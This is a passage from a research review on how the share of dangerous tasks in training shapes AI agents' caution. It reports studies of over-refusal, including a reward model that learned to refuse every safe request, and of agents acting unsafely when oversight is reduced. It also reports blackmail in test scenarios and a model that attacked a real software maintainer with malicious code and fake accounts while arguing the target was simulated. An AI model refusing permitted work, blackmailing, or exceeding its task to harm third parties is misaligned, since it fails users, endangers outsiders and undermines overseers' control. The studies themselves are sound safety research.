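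Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the original test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the scenarios. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the tests as training on the best artificial scenarios, and better in the audit.

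These results fit the idea that a model can learn to behave well only in a familiar kind of scenario. They don't show that the model recognised the scenarios as artificial, because behaviour learned from narrow examples might fail to generalise for other reasons. Most of the experiments also used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning.

Agents that defend computer networks can have the same problem. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents can exploit quirks of a simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. If the simulated attackers are too obvious, agents may also learn defences that rarely work against real attackers.

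### Do agents ask, check and stop?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents know when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the instructions, the tools or the environment. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file's details give the year as 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

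An agent earns a point for *paired accuracy* only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. This makes the measure useful for studying oversampling, because an agent can't improve its score just by becoming more cautious.

The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were not noticeably better at stopping when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Liu and colleagues ran the tests by May 2026, and newer models may do better.

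In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures to stop in these tasks, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output. Most of these failures therefore occurred because agents didn't act on evidence they had, rather than because the danger was hidden or they hadn't inspected enough.

Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better than their predecessors at completing tasks but worse at stopping. This could reflect a general shift towards action, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the change to the training mix.

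Agents may also need explicit permission to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with incomplete instructions, such as a request to let a delivery person into a house that didn't specify which person. Another language model simulated the tools and made the situations as risky as possible. Telling agents that they could quit raised their safety scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they had to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the scores by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

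Under the stricter instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58% and lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score, while the smallest Llama model never quit.

The small average drop in helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers chose every task for its risks. Most models also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they could quit, so their scores had little room to fall. An agent that quits 72% of such tasks might be good at spotting danger, or it might quit most tasks of any kind. The study had no matched safe tasks to distinguish these possibilities.

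Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, did include safe counterparts. They took 157 records of agents at work, cut each one off at a risky moment, edited them to produce 1,249 test cases, and asked a model for the next step. In one record, the user had asked for a computer to be shut down at midnight, and an edit changed the software running on it from a video editor to an intensive-care monitor. The agent could safely do what the user had asked in some cases, but in others every way of doing it was unsafe, so the agent had to hold off, for example by asking for confirmation or suggesting an alternative.

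| Models | Unsafe steps when a safe way exists | Unsafe steps when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do the task. When there was a safe way, the leading models rarely refused, so their low rates of unsafe action in those cases did not come from refusing everything. Open-weight models with extra safety training refused more of those cases than other open-weight models did.

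Gathering more information was often a safe step, but not always, because a step counted as unsafe if it advanced the risk or failed to prevent it. When there was no safe way to carry out the request, the leading models' unsafe steps were mostly carrying it out anyway or gathering information.

The models also relied on other people's checks. In 86 cases, a model that had acted safely in the original scenario was given a version with less oversight, for instance one where the user had approved the action in advance and was no longer available. The model acted unsafely in 45 of these cases (52%). Caution matters more when oversight is reduced, because nobody else is left to catch a mistake.

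These figures depend on a panel of three language models that rated each step. In a validation test with a larger panel, safety ratings matched human judgments 79% of the time. AURA-Eval also ends after a single step, so it can't show whether an agent that looked for more information would have stopped once it found a warning.

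## What changing the share of dangerous tasks does to language models

The tests in the last section mostly compared finished models, so they show little about the effect of the training mix. Some developers and researchers have also published results from training itself. The most useful of these separate plainly safe requests, such as mathematics problems, from borderline ones, which are harmless but resemble something harmful. A model that becomes cautious only about borderline requests may have trouble telling them from dangerous ones. If a model also starts refusing mathematics problems, ambiguity is a much less likely explanation.

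### Five harmful tasks for every harmless one

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives exact figures for the training mix of Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. The company first trained a separate version of the model for safety, the safety teacher, on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. It then used distillation to train the final model to match this teacher and a second one that specialised in coding and reasoning.

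Safety tasks made up 5% of the safety teacher's reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Harmful tasks were about 4% of the whole mix but 83% of the safety tasks. The 83% probably matters more for borderline requests, because safe cases can correct an agent's caution only if they share features with the dangerous ones, as in the "wipe" example. Most coding tasks have little in common with a request about poisons.

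During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher came to refuse 8.3% more harmful requests, in relative terms, and to comply with 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the teacher had before reinforcement learning, and complied with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. Reflection saw the same pattern in several rounds of development.

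The harmless test requests were probably borderline, since Reflection averages the results over categories of harm. The figures are therefore weak evidence about plainly safe requests. We also can't tell from them how much of the change came from the five-to-one ratio, because the comparison is between a model before and after reinforcement learning, not between models trained at different ratios.

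Some of the danger may have been hidden from the model. The training included jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise. The automatic judge that scored the answers had access to the original requests, but the model received only the disguised versions. Where the model couldn't tell whether a request was harmful, the five-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless tasks acted as a base rate. If answering a harmful request loses as much reward as refusing a harmless one, the model should answer such a request only if its wording is more than five times as common among harmless tasks as among harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, the wording would only have to be more common among harmless tasks.

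Reflection also compared two sizes of safety teacher in an early round. With the same data and training recipe, going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 3.1%. If over-refusal had come entirely from hidden danger, a larger model could have reduced it only by becoming more willing to answer all requests that looked the same, including harmful ones. That may explain part of the change, but the large drop in over-refusal with only a small loss of safety suggests that the larger model was also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

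This is consistent with the limited-capacity explanation, but also with others. A larger model tends to learn more from the same number of examples, and it starts with more knowledge from earlier training, such as what killing a Python process means.

In other tests, Beam's refusal rate didn't closely match how dangerous the task was. It refused 4.9% of the questions in an advanced biology test, the second-highest rate among 13 models. But it never refused a simulated task that involved altering DNA sequences to get them past safety screening. That task required software tools, and Beam's safety training with tools focused on hijacked instructions and dangerous tool calls, so the training may not have carried over to altering DNA sequences.

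### OpenAI's experiments with the ratio

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) varied the share of dangerous tasks directly in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, using OpenAI models that are now old. They added a second reward to the usual helpfulness score. A language model checked each answer for simple features, such as an apology or a judgmental remark, and this second reward depended on whether those features suited the request. Refusing a safe request therefore reduced the reward immediately.

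The standard mix contained equal numbers of requests the model should firmly refuse and requests it should answer. Changing this ratio produced a clear trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal. Adding more safety prompts of every kind also made the model safer, and over-refusal rose only slightly. The balance between the two kinds of prompt therefore seems to have mattered more than the total number.

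The safe test requests were largely borderline, such as summarising a news article about a crime. A different comparison gives some evidence about plainly safe requests. In a human evaluation, a model trained on people's ratings of safety answers avoided over-refusal in 84.7% of cases, and a model with no safety data did so in 98.1%. On a test of difficult science questions, the first model scored 39.8% and the second 38.5%. If the extra caution had spread to ordinary questions, the first model should have scored lower than the second.

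The ratio experiments can't show which route caused the trade-off. Mu and colleagues ran them on a model trained with about 0.5% of the computation used for their largest one, so its capacity may have been too small. The standard training run also went through each safety prompt only once, so the trade-off might have faded with more training. Some of the borderline requests may also have been hard to judge from the text alone.

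The model's replies to people in distress were poor in style when such prompts were about a quarter as common in the training mix as requests it should answer. Making the two equally common improved those replies without making the model less safe elsewhere. The theory predicts this when a model can recognise a kind of situation but needs more practice with it.

In an early run, Mu and colleagues used human ratings to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then trained a language model to earn high scores from it. The language model refused every safe request in their test set. This was the most extreme overcaution in the project, and it came from a very small part of the data.

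They traced the failure to the balance of good and bad refusals in the data. The data contained plenty of highly rated refusals of requests that the model should refuse, but only a third of the data for safe requests included a badly rated refusal. Good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data was only 1% of the reward model's training set.

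Mu and colleagues stopped the model from refusing everything by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal and training again, though the new model still refused too much. The requests had not changed, so the earlier model's caution can't have come from the number of dangerous requests or from missing information in the input. The reward model had learned that refusals are good without learning when they are good, much as the "wipe" weight took on part of a penalty that should have gone to the label.

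### Results from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Its results apply only partly to reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't train the model on its own answers. If the model starts to refuse a safe request, training corrects this only if the examples include a similar request with a helpful answer.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, translation and programming. This made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, so the researchers mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. When fine-tuned without safety examples, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 20% of harmful test requests on average. Adding random examples from a safety dataset called Aegis lowered this to 7.5%, while adding the same number from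 another dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59%.

Training a language model on more dangerous tasks can make it less safe if the example answers teach the wrong response. When Zhang and colleagues added more examples from BeaverTails to training on mathematics, the model became less safe, and they suggest that the dataset contains too many poor examples. Adding examples from Aegis helped at first, but in some cases adding still more made the model less safe again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

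Zhang and colleagues separated harmful requests that a model already refused from those it answered unsafely, and paired both kinds with an identical refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely improved safety more. Two training sets with the same share of dangerous requests can therefore have quite different effects, depending on what the model still gets wrong.

Safer models generally refused more of the borderline requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. At one safety example per 100, the models' accuracy on their ordinary tasks generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. Caution again seems to have increased mainly for borderline requests. But every model had just trained on thousands of examples of the task it was tested on, which would keep it from refusing that task. This may be why Llama 3 kept answering mathematics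 problems here, although another version of it refused nearly all of them in the experiments on refusal triggers.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares training sets of equal size with and without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The paper's own set contains 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 of these look-alikes. The table shows results for Llama 3.1, and its first two columns are averages over several tests.

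| Training set | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of look-alikes | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests | 2% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| 19,000 harmful requests | 2% | 49% | 59% | 37% |
| 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 look-alikes | 4% | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak, which includes look-alikes | 18% | 37% | 12% | 52% |

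Using eight times as many harmful requests hardly changed over-refusal, while replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes nearly halved it. In a second model, Qwen3.5, the larger harmful set raised refusals of look-alikes from 35% to 40%, and including look-alikes in the smaller set lowered them to 16%. However, including look-alikes also roughly doubled unsafe answers in both models. Li and colleagues chose their harmful requests for variety instead of at random, so the look-alikes may not account for the whole difference.

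The last two columns show that the benefit can depend on the test. Li and colleagues based their method for writing look-alikes on the one behind FalseReject, and their model did much better on that test than on XSTest. The model trained on WildJailbreak did better on XSTest. If the look-alikes had worked only by lowering the overall share of dangerous tasks, they should have helped about equally on both tests. The results fit the shared-features explanation better, since each set of look-alikes would mainly correct the model's response to the features it contains. Because all of these tests use borderline requests, they can't show whether caution also spread to plainly safe ones.

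### Does later training undo the caution?

Beam became less cautious during distillation, but later training doesn't reliably make a model less cautious. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used direct preference optimisation to train four language models on tasks with simulated tools. This method shows a model pairs of recorded attempts and makes the better one more likely. The model doesn't try new actions during training, so the method is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to trial and error.

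When Plaut trained the models for safety and then for helpfulness, about 84% of the gain in safety remained, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. In the reverse order, only about 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained. Each stage penalised moving away from the model it started with, but that penalty applied equally in both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference. Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was less effective.

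In one task, the user tells the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed the amount before safety training, but asked the user to confirm it afterwards. This is sensible caution, but in many tasks an agent could do better by using its tools to find a safe way to finish the job. Plaut's data included attempts like this, which scored highly for both safety and helpfulness, but the trained models rarely learned to make them. Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. This happened even when Plaut rewarded both together, though that version had much less training data.

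The study changed the order and goal of training, but not the share of dangerous tasks. Nearly all of its tasks carried some risk, so it can't show whether agents became more cautious on tasks without risk. But it does suggest that developers who oversample dangerous tasks should correct any overcaution by training on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, instead of assuming that general training for helpfulness will remove it.

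### Acting unsafely when the danger is visible

Ambiguity also doesn't explain every unsafe action. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no harm resulted.

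Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

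Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't directly test the effect of oversampling. But missing information can't explain these attacks, because the models had the evidence in their input and could use it to answer a question.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. These invalid arguments always favoured continuing the attack. If the model had made them only because the danger was ambiguous, some of its mistakes should have favoured stopping. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training put too much weight on completing tasks,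 though their evidence for this is indirect.

This result complicates a test that earlier sections recommended. A network that can report whether a volume is the only copy has kept the information on the label, but it may still not use that information when deciding what to do. Adding dangerous episodes would help only if they covered the kind of long task in which the failure occurs and the reward made the unsafe action clearly worse than giving up on the task.

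The models sometimes identified their situation as a possible simulation, which may have made them more likely to attack. The researchers judge that this happened too rarely in most of the models to change the main findings.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each of these studies changed one or two of the relevant factors, often along with others. An experiment based on the volume example could vary each factor separately.

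The agent has the same choice and payoffs as before, except that the penalty for deleting an only copy is 10 instead of 100. This raises the break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, so the researchers can train on both sides of it without making danger too rare to learn from. Only copies make up 1%, 10% or 20% of training episodes, and the agent trains under one of three conditions:

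1. Visible danger without look-alikes. Every volume has an accurate label. Requests about only copies say "wipe", and all the others say "clean up".
2. Visible danger with look-alikes. The labels are the same, but half of the requests about replaceable volumes also say "wipe". These take the place of other safe requests, so the share of danger doesn't change.
3. Hidden danger. The volumes have no labels, and the wording is the same for both kinds.

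With two model sizes, there are 18 combinations. Five runs of each would help distinguish real effects from chance, and saving the models at intervals would show the effect of training length without extra runs. Plaut's training took about 20 hours per configuration on one graphics processor. At that rate, 90 runs would take 75 processor-days, although reinforcement learning would probably need more.

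To avoid the other effects described earlier, the researchers should leave chance outcomes at their natural frequencies, set a fixed penalty for failures instead of a limit on the average, and use the same program to write both the safe and the dangerous episodes.

The main measurement is how often the agent asks about replaceable volumes that were not in its training data, with separate results for "clean up" and "wipe" requests. If the result for tables carries over to the network, it should rarely ask about labelled replaceable volumes at any of the three shares. Each of the other explanations predicts a different pattern:

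| Cause of overcaution | Where the agent asks too often | Larger model | Longer training | Adding look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | Unlabelled volumes, after training at 10% or 20% but not at 1% | No effect | No effect | No effect, because all volumes already look alike |
| Unfinished training | Labelled volumes, more at higher shares | May speed up learning | Removes the problem | May speed up learning |
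| Limited capacity | Labelled volumes, more at higher shares | Reduces the problem | Little effect | May move the errors to other volumes |
| Shared features | Labelled volumes in "wipe" requests, at every share | Uncertain | Little effect | Removes the problem |

For shared features, the share of dangerous tasks may have little effect by the end of training, as in the original "wipe" example, though a higher share would get the agent to the same result sooner. The first few dangerous tasks could therefore matter more than any further increase in their share, and researchers who compared only 10% with 20% might wrongly conclude that training on danger had no side effects.

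The prediction is sharpest when danger is hidden. The agent should switch from deleting to asking when the share of dangerous tasks is somewhere between 1% and 10%, with no further change at 20%. If the researchers restored the penalty of 100, the break-even probability would fall below 1%, and the agent should ask at all three shares. A KL penalty or a few weak cues would make the switch more gradual, but the switching point should still move when the payoffs change.

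A small model early in training could be overcautious for three of the four reasons in the table at once, even when every label is visible. The researchers should therefore compare the two sizes only once further training has stopped changing their behaviour. Otherwise, if the larger model only learns faster, the difference would look like evidence that limited capacity makes the smaller one overcautious.

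Developers should also ask each trained agent, in a separate conversation, whether a given volume is the only copy. If the agent can't tell from a clear label, it needs more capacity or better training in reading labels. If it answers correctly but still asks the owner about replaceable volumes, it isn't using that information when it acts, and developers should train it on the decision itself.
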